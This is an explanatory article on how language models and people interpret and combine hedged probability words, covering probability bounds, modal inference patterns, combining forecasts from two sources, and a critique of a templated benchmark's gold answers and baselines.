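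The question also has to make clear whether it asks for the speaker's probability or the model's own. If a model has to say how likely it is that Mars is in fact the nearest planet, it should rely on its own knowledge and give Tara's opinion little weight. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested the own judgment of 18 open models by stating false claims in various ways and then asking whether the claims were true. Weak hedges ("The capital of France might be London") and reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes ...") were among the least persuasive forms. A hedge should make a claim less persuasive to a listener, but this result doesn't show whether the models can tell what the brother thinks.

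Belem and colleagues open their paper with an example that mixes the two questions. They asked ChatGPT to write a headline for each of two nearly identical passages about a research team. In one, the scientists think it "probable" that human activities are the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it. In the other, they think it "probable" that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, and ChatGPT used the weaker words "suggests" and "possible link". The first headline overstates the scientists' confidence and the second understates it. But a headline also affects what its readers believe, and a careful human editor might have toned down the second one too. The numerical question is better evidence because it is only about the speaker's view.

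### Later evidence from "Do I believe that?"

Belem and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so their numbers describe only older models. Petridis and colleagues cite the finding but gave their 19 newer models the words alone, without a speaker or a statement, so their results can't show whether the shift persists.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) is the closest follow-up. Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families a user's statement such as "I suppose that X", followed by "Do I suppose that X?" The models could answer yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer was always yes, whether or not X was true. The 1,000 claims used as X, half of them false, come from a benchmark that Suzgun and colleagues introduced in 2025.

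With "I believe", the models were right 28 points more often when X was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed to −14 with "I seriously doubt". A model that only checked whether X was true would answer Yes to doubts about true claims, and the gap would stay positive. The negative gap fits a model that judges whether the doubt is justified.

The larger models did better when the hedge was a number. The five largest were right at least 73% of the time, and usually more than 90%, when the user claimed to be anywhere from 0% to 80% confident. At "100% confident", their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points. The smaller models did poorly even at "80% confident". All ten models averaged 57% on false claims with that phrase, so the five smallest averaged at most 41%.

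Nguyen and Salim also sampled the models' step-by-step reasoning and found that in 43% of cases the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, they answered correctly in only 25% of these cases, compared with 76% of the rest. For ordinary belief verbs such as "think" and "suppose", telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. The models can apparently report a user's belief but often judge whether the claim is true instead.

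However, an instruction that just made the models more likely to answer Yes would also raise the score, because Yes is always correct. Nguyen and Salim did guard against this in a separate experiment, where they reduced how much a model's answer drew on the words of the claim. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. No other model improved as clearly.

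### Choosing facts for a test

Neutral facts are suitable for testing how a model interprets a word, but even these have different base rates. A barbecue with vegetarian food, for example, is more common than a boss with a stereo amplifier. Belem and colleagues therefore combined every likelihood word with all 60 unverifiable statements, so that differences between the facts could not favor any word. If "unlikely" appeared only with deaths and "likely" only with meetings, a tester could not separate the effect of the word from the effect of the event's severity.

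Measuring interference instead takes facts that the model knows to be true or false, with each word attached to both:

interference = mean answer on true facts − mean answer on false facts

A tester should calculate the shift between true and false facts separately for each word, because "possible" may dominate an average. People need to answer the same items too, since some shift is sometimes reasonable. If the test used only true facts, the effect of the model's own belief would look like a difference in how it understands the word. For example, a model that takes "likely" to mean 70% but gives 7% weight to its own belief about the fact would answer about 72% on true facts and 65% on false ones.

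## What follows when hedged statements are combined?

The right conclusion from two hedged statements depends on how their facts are related, which likelihood words don't indicate. Suppose it is likely that Ana is at the shop and likely that Ben is there. If "likely" means 70%, the probability that both are there can be anything from 40% to 70%. Multiplying the two probabilities to get 49% is right only if the facts are independent, meaning that learning one does not change the probability of the other.

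### Two likely facts

The range of 40% to 70% comes from four possible cases: both people are at the shop, only Ana is, only Ben is, or neither is. Each person has a 70% chance of being there, so if x is the probability that both are, the probability is 0.70 − x for Ana alone and the same for Ben alone. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that neither is there is x − 0.40. None of these can be negative, so x must be between 0.40 and 0.70.

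| | Ben there | Ben away |
|---|---|---|
| Ana there | x | 0.70 − x |
| Ana away | 0.70 − x | x − 0.40 |

None of these can be negative, so x is at least 0.40 and at most 0.70. Such limits are called probability bounds, or Fréchet bounds. They are the lowest and highest probabilities a combined statement can have when nothing is known about how its parts depend on each other. Both limits are possible. If somebody always has to mind the shop, x is 0.40. If Ana and Ben always work the same shifts, neither is ever there alone and x is 0.70.

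The probability that both are there, x, determines the probabilities of the other combinations. The probability that at least one is there is 1.40 − x, and the probability that exactly one is there is 1.40 − 2x.

| Conclusion from two facts at 70% | If independent | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 40% | 70% |
| At least one | 91% | 70% | 100% |
| Exactly one | 42% | 0% | 60% |

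The last two rows are both possible meanings of "Ana or Ben is there". The probability that at least one is there is 70% or more, which always counts as likely, but the probability that exactly one is there is 60% or less, which never does. A test question that only says "or" therefore has two defensible answers, however Ana's presence is related to Ben's.

For any two facts with probabilities a and b, the bounds are:

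max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

Here "or" means at least one. The table applies these formulas to other pairs of phrases, using the medians from the 123-person survey.

| Premises | Both, if independent | Both, bounds | At least one, if independent | At least one, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely, highly likely | 81% | 80–90% | 99% | 90–100% |
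| About even, about even | 25% | 0–50% | 75% | 50–100% |
| Likely, unlikely | 14% | 0–20% | 76% | 70–90% |
| Unlikely, unlikely | 4% | 0–20% | 36% | 20–40% |

The relation between the facts matters most in the middle of the scale. Two facts that are each "about even" may always be true together or never. The probability that both are true therefore has a range of 50 percentage points, compared with 10 for two "highly likely" facts.

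Some answers are wrong however the facts are related. If one fact is likely and the other unlikely, the probability that both are true can't exceed 20%, so a model that answers "likely" is wrong. If both facts are likely, "unlikely" is always wrong, but "about even" and "likely" can each be right, depending on the facts. A test that accepts only one of those two answers must state that the facts are independent, or use facts so unrelated that any reader would assume they are. Sileo and Moens calculate their gold answers with ProbLog, a programming language that treats separately stated facts as independent.

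### Longer chains of facts

Small doubts add up when a conclusion depends on many claims. If five claims are independent and each is highly likely, at 90%, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If we don't know how the claims are related, the probability may be as low as 50%.

This worst case follows from a general result that is usually associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, although Patrick Suppes proved it first, in 1966. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) puts it, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Uncertainty here is simply improbability, or 1 minus the probability:

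1 − P(conclusion) ≤ sum of (1 − P(premise)) over all premises

The reason is that a valid argument's conclusion can't be false while all its premises are true. So whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, and the probability of at least one false premise is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. If five premises each have a 10% chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 50% chance of being false. For Ana and Ben, the sum is 30% + 30% = 60%, so the conclusion has at least a 40% chance of being true, the same lower bound as before.

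A wheel with ten equal slots shows that the worst case can happen. Suppose the first fact is that the ball will miss slot 1, the second that it will miss slot 2, and so on up to slot 5. Each fact has a probability of 90%, but all five are true only if the ball lands in one of the other five slots, which has a probability of 50%. The five 10% doubts add up to 50% because no two of the facts can be false together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the limit can be reached whenever the premises are consistent with each other and the conclusion needs every one of them.

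The next table compares independent facts with the worst case, which is the second number in each cell.

| Number of facts | Likely (70%) | Highly likely (90%) | Almost certain (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% / 40% | 81% / 80% | 90% / 90% |
| 3 | 34% / 10% | 73% / 70% | 86% / 85% |
| 5 | 17% / 0% | 59% / 50% | 77% / 75% |
| 10 | 3% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 60% / 50% |

When a few very probable facts are combined, assuming they are independent gives nearly the lowest possible probability that all of them are true. That probability is highest when the facts are either all true or all false, and it then equals the probability of a single fact. A reader who calls five highly likely facts "highly likely" together has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that they are nearly always all true or all false.

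Subtracting the premises' total uncertainty from 100% gives only a lower limit on the conclusion's probability, and the limit is loose if some premises aren't needed. Suppose A is highly likely (90%), B and C are each likely (70%), and D is about even (50%). The conclusion is "A, and at least one of B and C". The premises' uncertainties add up to 10 + 30 + 30 + 50 = 120%, which sets no limit. But the conclusion doesn't depend on D, and without D the sum is 70%, so the conclusion is at least 30% probable.

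Adams found a tighter limit by weighting each premise's uncertainty according to how much the conclusion depends on that premise. An essential premise, such as A, has a weight of 1. B and C each have a weight of 1/2 because either can replace the other, and D has a weight of 0 because the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The weighted uncertainties add up to 10 + 15 + 15 = 40%, so the conclusion is at least 60% probable. The bounds for pairs give the same result, since "B or C" is at least 70% probable and combining that with A gives at least 90 + 70 − 100 = 60%. If A, B and C are independent, the answer is 0.9 × 0.91 = 82%. With or without independence, D should make no difference to a model's answer, so adding such a premise is a simple way to check whether the model's answer just changes with every hedge in the prompt.

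### "Probably" as "more likely than not"

All of these percentages depend on a dictionary that turns words into numbers. Philosophers and linguists have another standard that doesn't need one. They take "probably A" to mean that A is more likely than not, that is, that its probability is above 50%. The survey median of 70 for "probably" is compatible with this threshold, because people who have to give one number choose a typical case rather than the point where the word starts to apply.

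Seth Yalcin used intuitions about such words to draw up a list of valid and invalid inferences in 2010, which Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, reprint with one addition. An inference is valid if the conclusion holds in every case where the premises do. One of the valid patterns is:

> Probably A and B. So, probably A.

"Probably A and B" implies "probably A". A is true whenever A and B are both true, so A is at least as probable as "A and B", and if the combination is above 50%, so is A. The argument works for any threshold, so people who use "probably" only above 60% or 80% should accept it too. For the same reason, "probably A" implies "probably A or B".

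The reverse pattern is invalid:

> Probably A. Probably B. So, probably A and B.

If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 60%, the premises "probably A" and "probably B" are both true, but "A and B" has a probability of only 36%. Hasan and colleagues include this pattern in their test and call it "conjunctivitis", a joke by the philosopher Henry Kyburg.

Kyburg's lottery paradox illustrates the same point with nearly certain premises. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, with a probability of 99.9%. But "ticket 1 will lose, and ticket 2 will lose, and so on to ticket 1,000" means that no ticket wins, which is impossible. Each premise has an uncertainty of 0.1%, and the combined statement has an uncertainty of 100%, which is again the full sum of the premises' uncertainties.

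In the lottery paradox, it seems rational to accept anything that is probable enough, to accept "A and B" if one accepts both A and B, and never to accept something known to be impossible, but these three principles can't all be right. Kyburg gave up the second. If a model follows Kyburg, its answer that each ticket will almost certainly lose doesn't commit it to answering that they all will.

An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. If the probabilities of A and B add up to more than 150%, the probability of "A and B" must be above 50%, so two highly likely facts are probably both true, whether or not they are independent. For two independent facts that are each "likely", whether both are probably true depends on which survey's value for "likely" is used, because one gives a 49% chance and the other 56%. The inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B"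 is still invalid, because it doesn't hold for every pair of probable facts.

This causes a problem for the wording of test questions. For example, "Savir will probably be at the party" doesn't follow from "Savir might be at the party". For invalid conclusions like this one, Hasan and colleagues give No as the gold answer to "Is it true that ...?" and Yes as the gold answer to "Is it false that ...?". Strictly, the premise supports neither answer, because a person who might come may also be 90% likely to come. Their question "Does it follow that ...?" avoids this problem, since the answer is No however likely Savir is to come. A model that answers No to both of the other questions is marked wrong on the second, though it may have recognized that the premise doesn't settle either.

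Whether "probably" includes a probability of exactly 50% affects which inferences are valid. Hasan and colleagues define "probably" as a probability of at least 50%, and they count the step from "probably A" to "not probably not A" as valid. But by that definition a fair coin will probably land heads and will also probably land tails, so the step fails. The step is valid under Holliday and Icard's definition, "more likely than not".

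Hasan and colleagues describe thresholds that the linguist Daniel Lassiter proposed for "might" and "must". "Might" requires a probability that is more than trivial, and "must" requires one close to the maximum. "Probably" implies "might" because the threshold for "might" is lower. As with "probably", if each of two things might happen, it doesn't follow that both might happen together. For example, a coin might land heads and might land tails, but it can't do both on the same toss.

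Asking people which inferences they accept would not settle which ones a test should count as correct. Holliday and Icard point to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983) in which people judged "A and B" to be more likely than A alone, which no assignment of probabilities allows. A model that reproduced this judgment would be wrong in the same way people are, so a tester has to decide in advance whether the score should measure agreement with human judgments or correctness.

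### Which inferences are in dispute?

Some patterns with "if" are valid only if the "if" sentence is certain. One example that Hasan and colleagues give of a valid inference runs roughly like this:

> If Savir comes to the party, Ashwin will come too. Ashwin probably won't come. So, Savir probably won't come.

As worded, the example is valid. The first sentence rules out Savir coming without Ashwin, so Savir is at least as likely as Ashwin to stay away. But the formula printed beside the example makes the first premise only probable, and the inference is then invalid. Suppose the probabilities are 40% that both come, 35% that only Savir comes and 25% that neither does. Ashwin then probably stays away (60%), and if Savir comes, Ashwin probably comes too (40 of 75, or 53%). Both premises hold, but Savir has only a 25% chance of staying away.

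The same numbers are a counterexample to another pattern that Hasan and colleagues describe as valid, which infers "B is at least as likely as A" from "probably, if A then B", because Savir has a 75% chance of coming and Ashwin only 40%. The patterns are misstated, and a tester can fix them by stating the "if" sentence as a fact.

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate inference patterns on which experts largely agree from controversial ones. One controversial pattern goes from "if A, then B" to "if not B, then not A". This usually sounds fine, but someone who says "If it's raining, then it's not raining hard" would hardly accept "If it's raining hard, then it's not raining".

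This step is valid under the textbook rule that "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true, and some tests of language models rely on that rule. Holliday and colleagues note that almost all specialists reject it as an account of ordinary "if". Under the rule, "if this coin is flipped, it will land heads" would become more probable as a flip became less likely, but in ordinary English its probability stays at 50%.

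Another disputed inference goes from "The dog is either indoors or else must be in the garden" and "It isn't true that the dog must be in the garden" to "The dog is indoors." Although this looks like simple elimination of one option, the second statement may mean only that nobody is sure where the dog is. Holliday and colleagues treat this pattern as controversial, so it is a poor choice for a test with one gold answer.

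Theorists also disagree about the role of probability in the meaning of "likely". The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed an influential theory that explains comparisons of likelihood by ranking possible situations, without using numbers. Yalcin showed that the 1991 version of this theory wrongly implies that if A is at least as likely as B, and at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as "B or C". On a fair die, a 1 is as likely as a 2 and as likely as a 3, but only half as likely as "a 2 or a 3". Yalcin and Lassiter therefore proposed that words such as "likely" refer to probabilities, which gives the right result for every pattern in the list.

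Holliday and Icard found that getting all the patterns on the list right doesn't require numbers either. It is enough to rank situations and count A as at least as likely as B when each way B could happen can be matched with its own way for A to happen that ranks at least as high. Marushak writes in *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* that many see this as undercutting the case for putting probability into the meaning of words such as "likely".

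A weaker rule also gets every pattern on the list right. It requires only that a comparison between two statements come out the same when the cases they share are left out. The simplest set of claims that is consistent with this rule but fits no probabilities involves five possibilities. Holliday and Icard illustrate it with countries that could win the World Cup:

1. Argentina or England is more likely to win than China or Denmark.
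2. Brazil or China is more likely to win than Argentina or Denmark.
3. Denmark is more likely to win than Argentina or China.
4. Argentina, China or Denmark is more likely to win than Brazil or England.

No probabilities fit all four claims. If each country's initial stands for its probability, adding the first three claims gives A + B + C + D + E > 2A + 2C + 2D. Subtracting A + C + D from both sides leaves B + E > A + C + D, which contradicts the fourth claim. Holliday and Icard doubt that English speakers would notice a contradiction. A model that accepts all four claims has made an error in probability, but it is much less clear that it has misunderstood the English.

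Another objection goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued that some pairs of events cannot be compared in likelihood. On that view, there may be no answer to whether rain in Oslo tomorrow is at least as likely as a change of government in Peru within five years. These disputes hardly affect the basic patterns with "and", "or" and "might", on which the rival theories agree.

### Two sources on the same event

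Two hedged statements can also be about the same event. Suppose two doctors each think a patient is likely to recover, and we take "likely" to mean 70%. Multiplying 70% by 70% would be a mistake, because that gives the probability that two independent events both happen, and here there is only one event. The combined probability depends on how much information the second opinion adds to the first.

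The answer is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the doctors have independent evidence, the combined odds are:

combined odds = (first doctor's odds × second doctor's odds) / prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before either doctor had any evidence. Both doctors have already taken them into account, so multiplying the doctors' odds counts the prior twice, and dividing by the prior odds removes one copy. A probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. If the prior was 50%, its odds are 1, and the combined odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or a probability of 84.5%, which is closer to "highly likely" than to "likely". If both doctors read the same scan in the same way, the second opinion adds no evidence and the probability stays at 70%.

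Independence means something slightly different here than it did for Ana and Ben. The two doctors' opinions will usually agree, because they are about the same patient. The formula requires that one doctor's findings don't help to predict the other's, both among patients who go on to recover and among those who don't.

The prior matters as much as the independence of the evidence:

| Probability before any evidence | After two independent opinions of 70% |
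|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 84.5% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 38% |

The last row is correct, although it looks wrong at first. If 90% of such patients recover and a doctor gives this one only a 70% chance, the doctor must have found something worrying. A second doctor with a separate worry makes recovery even less likely. Whether "likely" is good or bad news therefore depends on what the listener expected, so a test question that doesn't state the prior has no single correct answer.

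If "likely" means 70%, two "likely" statements about independent facts give a 49% chance that both are true. Two "likely" statements about the same event give 70% if they rest on the same evidence, and 84.5% if their evidence is independent and the prior is even. A model that always multiplies, always repeats "likely" or always strengthens it will get only one of these three cases right.

### What people do with two forecasts

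People often treat two matching verbal forecasts as stronger than one. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2021), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants and found that people who hear "likely" from two advisors tend to conclude "very likely". People are more inclined to average numeric forecasts, so two forecasts of 60% remain 60%. The difference appeared for hypothetical and real events, for probabilities above and below 50%, and for forecasts seen together or one after the other. It also affected participants' subsequent consumer choices.

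Mislavsky and Gaertig thought that the level of the forecasts determines which way people move their estimates, up if the probabilities are high and down if they are low. But they had used only variants of "likely" and "unlikely", which also differ in whether they draw attention to the event happening (positive) or not happening (negative). Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, separated the two explanations by adding "a chance", which is positive but fairly low (42% on average), and "not completely certain", which is negative but higher (52%).

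In their first study, 597 people in Britain and Ireland rated how likely a company's shares were to rise within a year, on a scale from 1 ("nearly impossible") to 10 ("nearly certain"). They gave one rating after an analyst's forecast and another after a second analyst made the same forecast.

| Forecast, given twice | Rating after one | Rating after two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rather likely | 7.03 | 8.04 | +1.01 |
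| A chance | 5.91 | 6.77 | +0.86 |
| Not completely certain | 5.49 | 4.97 | −0.52 |
| Rather unlikely | 4.15 | 3.49 | −0.66 |
| 60–70% | 6.71 | 7.21 | +0.50 |
| 30–40% | 4.77 | 5.32 | +0.55 |

Both positive phrases moved the ratings up and both negative phrases moved them down, whatever their level. Numbers also had an effect, contrary to the earlier finding. Even a forecast of 30–40% made a rise seem more likely when a second analyst repeated it. Teigen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their scale had labels only at its ends, while people in the earlier studies could tick the range that both advisors had named.

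No single prior justifies all of these shifts, though some might be reasonable, because the formula for two sources moves an estimate away from the prior, and the prior need not be 50%. Under that formula, the repeated 30–40% should raise the rating only if people's expectation before any forecast was below 4.77 on the scale, and the repeated "not completely certain" should lower it only if that expectation was above 5.49. Forecasts were assigned at random, so the groups should have started with about the same expectations. The wording itself must therefore have affected at least some of the ratings.

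The effect is also smaller than "likely and likely is very likely" suggests. In another of the studies, 98 people heard from two analysts that there was "a chance" of a profit. About 64% chose "a chance" as their own conclusion, 28% moved up to "a fair chance" and 8% moved down to "a small chance". When the phrase was "not certain", 88% of 102 people kept it.

Two different forecasts produced a similar pattern. In a study of 920 people, some judged single forecasts and others judged pairs. "A chance" and "rather likely" averaged 50.3% when judged separately, but people who heard both forecasts about the same shares answered 54.3%. "Rather unlikely" and "not completely certain" averaged 39.6% separately, and people who heard both answered 33.2%.

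The order of the forecasts can matter more than any of this. When the same people gave one rating after seeing the first forecast and another after seeing both, their final rating was 6.13 if the 30–40% forecast came first and 4.70 if the 60–70% forecast came first, although the analysts' information was the same in both cases. A test with two sources therefore needs to include both orders, for models as well as for people.

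None of these studies by Teigen and colleagues varied whether the analysts had used the same evidence, which should determine what follows from combining their statements. Strueder and Windschitl (2024) did vary this in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*. Participants estimated the chances of tennis doubles teams made up of randomly paired players, using forecasts from two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different player, in which case the second forecast contained new information.

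In the first study, 241 participants saw two identical forecasts per team, and they did take into account whether the scouts had separate evidence. On a nine-point scale, the second forecast moved their estimates towards the nearer end by an average of 0.38 points if the scouts had separate evidence and 0.22 if they had the same evidence. Verbal forecasts moved estimates more than numerical ones did (0.45 against 0.15 points). Strueder and Windschitl had expected people to pay more attention to the source of the evidence when the forecasts were verbal, but they detected no such difference. In a second study, where the two forecasts differed slightly, the averages were similar, at 0.36 points for separate evidence and 0.22 for shared evidence.

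People shifted in the right direction, but too little when the evidence was separate. If the scale's nine points are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, going from 70% to 84.5% takes about 1.2 points, three times the average shift. The comparison is rough, because the scale had no percentages and the formula only approximates how two players' skills combine. Shifting a little on shared evidence isn't necessarily a mistake, since two scouts who watch the same players can still correct each other's errors of judgment. In earlier research, people mostly ignored whether advisors' information overlapped. Strueder and Windschitl, who review that research, think their own results differ because their study made the overlap impossible to miss.

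The tennis trials could be given to a language model almost unchanged, with the scouts' evidence described in words. The human averages could not serve as the correct answers, because a model that always turned two "likely" forecasts into "very likely" would resemble many of the people in these studies but be wrong whenever both forecasts rested on the same evidence.

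## How was the first templated test built, and what did it find?

Sileo and Moens were the first to test whether language models can combine hedged statements, in a paper released in 2022 and presented at a conference in Toronto in July 2023. They used a program to write thousands of test items and calculate the correct answer to each, so the scores measure correctness rather than agreement with human habits. The small models they tried did little better than guessing before fine-tuning. Afterward, one of them answered 97.8% of the simpler items correctly. That score overstates what the model had learned about probability, because several wrong methods also pick the right answer on most items.

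### How the program writes an item

The program starts from 19 likelihood words, each with a template and a fixed value. The values come from the 123-person survey, except those for "certain" and "impossible", which come from Kent. There are only 14 different values, because several words share one. It draws three facts from bAbI and gives each a value and a word to match. Here is one result, from the copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data:

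| Fact | Likelihood word | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica is a mouse | unlikely | 20% |
| Brian is a rhino | probably | 70% |
| Jeff left the apple | about even | 50% |

Next, the program joins two of the three facts to make a conclusion. It can use "and", "or" with "or both" added, or "either ... or" with "but not both" added (which programmers call "xor"). The added words make clear which kind of "or" is meant. In this item, the conclusion is that Jessica is a mouse or Brian is a rhino or both. The premise about Jeff and the apple is irrelevant, so a model has to ignore it.

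ProbLog then calculates how probable the conclusion is. Its program for this item looks roughly like this:

```
0.2::factA.
0.7::factB.
0.5::factC.
conclusion :- or(factA, factB).
query(conclusion).
```

The first line means that fact A is true with a probability of 0.2 and false with a probability of 0.8, as in the coin-toss example in ProbLog's documentation. ProbLog adds the probabilities of all cases in which the conclusion is true. Only Jessica is as described in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, only Brian in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and both in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, so the conclusion has a probability of 76%.

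The gold answer is the word whose value is nearest to that total, here "we believe" at 75%. The program also picks a distractor at random from the words at least 40 points away, here "improbable" at 10%. The model must choose between two sentences that differ only in the likelihood word.

According to the paper, the 40 points are measured between the distractor and the calculated probability, but in the published examples they are measured between the distractor and the gold word. One conclusion, for example, has a calculated probability of 35%. Its gold word is "probably not" (25%), which is the nearest word at 10 points away, and its distractor is "probably" (70%). The distractor is therefore 35 points from the calculated probability and 45 points from the gold word.

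### Is "we believe" a fair gold answer?

The question is fair as a choice between two options, because "improbable" would be wrong even if the facts about Jessica and Brian were related. The probability that at least one of them is true would still be 70% to 90%.

"We believe" would not be fair as the only right answer among all 19 words, because it is the nearest word only between 72.5% and 77.5%. Ordinary differences in how people read the premises can put the conclusion outside that range. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 65% gets 72% for the conclusion, which is nearest to "likely", "probable" and "probably". A reader who takes it to mean 75% gets 80%, which is "a very good chance". By contrast, "about even" is the nearest word from 37.5% to 55%, because no word in the list has a value between 25% and 50%.

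"We believe" is also an odd way to state the result of a calculation, because it describes the opinion of an unidentified "we". Survey answers for "we believe" were more spread out than those for "likely" (± 15.0 against ± 11.3).

The gold answers at the ends of the scale have a more serious fault. Any probability below 1% becomes "impossible" and any above 97.5% becomes "certain", because those are the nearest words. In one example, there is almost no chance that Greg is white and little chance that Sandra grabbed the apple. The probability of both is 0.2%, so the gold answer is "impossible". That is false, because if two independent statements might each be true, they might both be true.

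This is common. Hugging Face shows the first 38 one-hop examples (items with a single round of combining, like the one above) and 33 consecutive ones from later in the set. Of these 71, nine have "impossible" or "certain" as the gold answer, and in six of those nine the calculated probability isn't 0 or 100%. "Impossible" is still the better choice if the other option is "probable", but a careful reader could reject both.

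Some conclusions are also tied between two phrases. One has a probability of 77.5%, halfway between "we believe" (75%) and "a very good chance" (80%), and the gold answer is "we believe". The tied phrase can't be the distractor because of the 40-point rule.

### Two rounds of combining

Sileo and Moens made a harder set with "two-hop" items. In these, "and", "or" and "xor" first combine the original facts into larger statements, and the conclusion then combines those statements. The paper refers to six sampled probabilities, and a one-hop item needs only three, so the larger statements presumably have hedges of their own.

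The middle round makes ProbLog more useful, because two larger statements can share a fact. In an invented example without the extra hedges, A, B and C are each "about even", so "A and B" and "B and C" each have a probability of 25%. Multiplying the two gives 6.25%, but that counts B twice. Both statements are true when A, B and C are all true, which has a probability of 12.5%. ProbLog gets this answer because it works from the original facts. The nearest words to 12.5% have a value of 10%, while someone who multiplied would choose "highly unlikely" (5%).

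Each of the two sets has 5,000 items, of which 10% are for validation (choosing between methods) and another 10% for the final test.

### Putting a likelihood word on a picture caption

The third set tests whether a model can choose the right word for a likelihood it has to judge for itself, with no hedged premises to combine. Its sentence pairs come from *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (UNLI; Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). Chen and colleagues took the pairs from an older collection and asked people how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first.

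In one pair, the premise describes a man in a white shirt taking a picture, and the conclusion is that a man takes a picture. The pair is rated 100%, so the gold answer is "It is certain that a man takes a picture", and a possible distractor is "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". Sileo and Moens turned about 61,000 pairs into items this way, using the same word values and 40-point rule.

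A model can fail here even if it interprets every likelihood word correctly. It may treat "unlikely" as 20%, as most people do, but its estimate of what the man is doing may differ from the raters'. This can't happen in the one-hop and two-hop sets, because the premises give all the probabilities.

### The scores

Sileo and Moens tested two models from 2019, each with a little over 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it, and RoBERTa fills in hidden words in a text. Neither could follow instructions, so Sileo and Moens calculated the probability each model assigned to the passage with the right word and with the wrong one. A model was counted as correct if it assigned the higher probability to the right version.

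A raw score of this kind favours common phrases and short sentences, so Sileo and Moens also tried dividing it by length, or by the score that the conclusion gets without its premises. They kept the method that did best on the validation items, which was dividing by length for GPT-2 and dividing by the score without premises for RoBERTa.

They also tested a RoBERTa model already trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Finally, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of their own sets in turn and tested it on all three. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

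| | One hop | Two hops | UNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Two human annotators | 97.0 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| GPT-2, zero-shot | 50.1 | 50.0 | 45.6 |
| RoBERTa, zero-shot | 63.4 | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI | 49.2 | 41.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on one hop | 97.8 | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on two hops | 85.0 | 91.1 | 62.3 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on UNLI | 62.4 | 64.3 | 84.4 |

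The human annotators were two language-technology researchers, who each answered 100 items per set. With so few items, the fine-tuned model's 0.8-point lead over them on one hop is too small to be meaningful. On UNLI they chose the wrong word in about a tenth of the items, even though the wrong word was always at least 40 points from the right one. They must sometimes have judged the event's likelihood very differently from the raters.

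Sileo and Moens report puzzlingly low agreement between annotators for one hop, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.70. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who average 97% accuracy can disagree on at most 6 items in 100. If the first and second options are correct equally often, that would give a kappa of at least 0.88.

Two of the zero-shot scores, 45.6% and 41.7%, are well below the 50% expected from guessing. A simple preference for one kind of word can produce scores that low. In the two-hop set, 57% of the gold words have values below "about even" and only 32% have values above it, because each "and" lowers the probability. A model that always chose the more confident of the two words would be right about 38% of the time. The model trained on MNLI scored 41.7% on this set, so it may have had a similar preference. MNLI includes the word "probably" 814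 times, but Sileo and Moens found almost no cases in it where hedged statements are combined.

### How much can a model get right without reading the premises?

The scores after fine-tuning are hard to interpret without knowing how well a model could score by ignoring the premises. Sileo and Moens don't report this baseline, but they publish how often each word is the gold answer in the validation items, which is enough to estimate it.

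In the UNLI set, "impossible" is the gold answer in 25.6% of items. It can be the distractor only if the gold word is "about even" or higher, which is true of about 55% of items. Each of those gold words has nine to eleven possible distractors, so "impossible" is the distractor in only about 6% of items. A model that chose "impossible" whenever it was an option would be right about four times in five. The opposite is true of "improbable", which is the gold answer in 1.4% of items and the distractor in about 6%.

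The same calculation works for every pair of words. Suppose a model is given only the two words and chooses the one that was more often right in its training set. The next table gives estimates of how often it would be right on each set. They assume that the program picks evenly among the permitted distractors and that the training items have the same mix of gold words as the validation items. In some pairs, the two words are right almost equally often, so the estimates could be off by a few points.

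| Word preferences learned from | One hop | Two hops | UNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 63 | 60 | 61 |
| Two hops | 58 | 67 | 62 |
| UNLI | 58 | 56 | 73 |

The fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 84.4% on UNLI, which is much less impressive given that a method that uses neither the caption nor the conclusion scored 73%. On one hop, the gap between 97.8% and 63% is too large for word preferences to explain, so the model must have used the premises.

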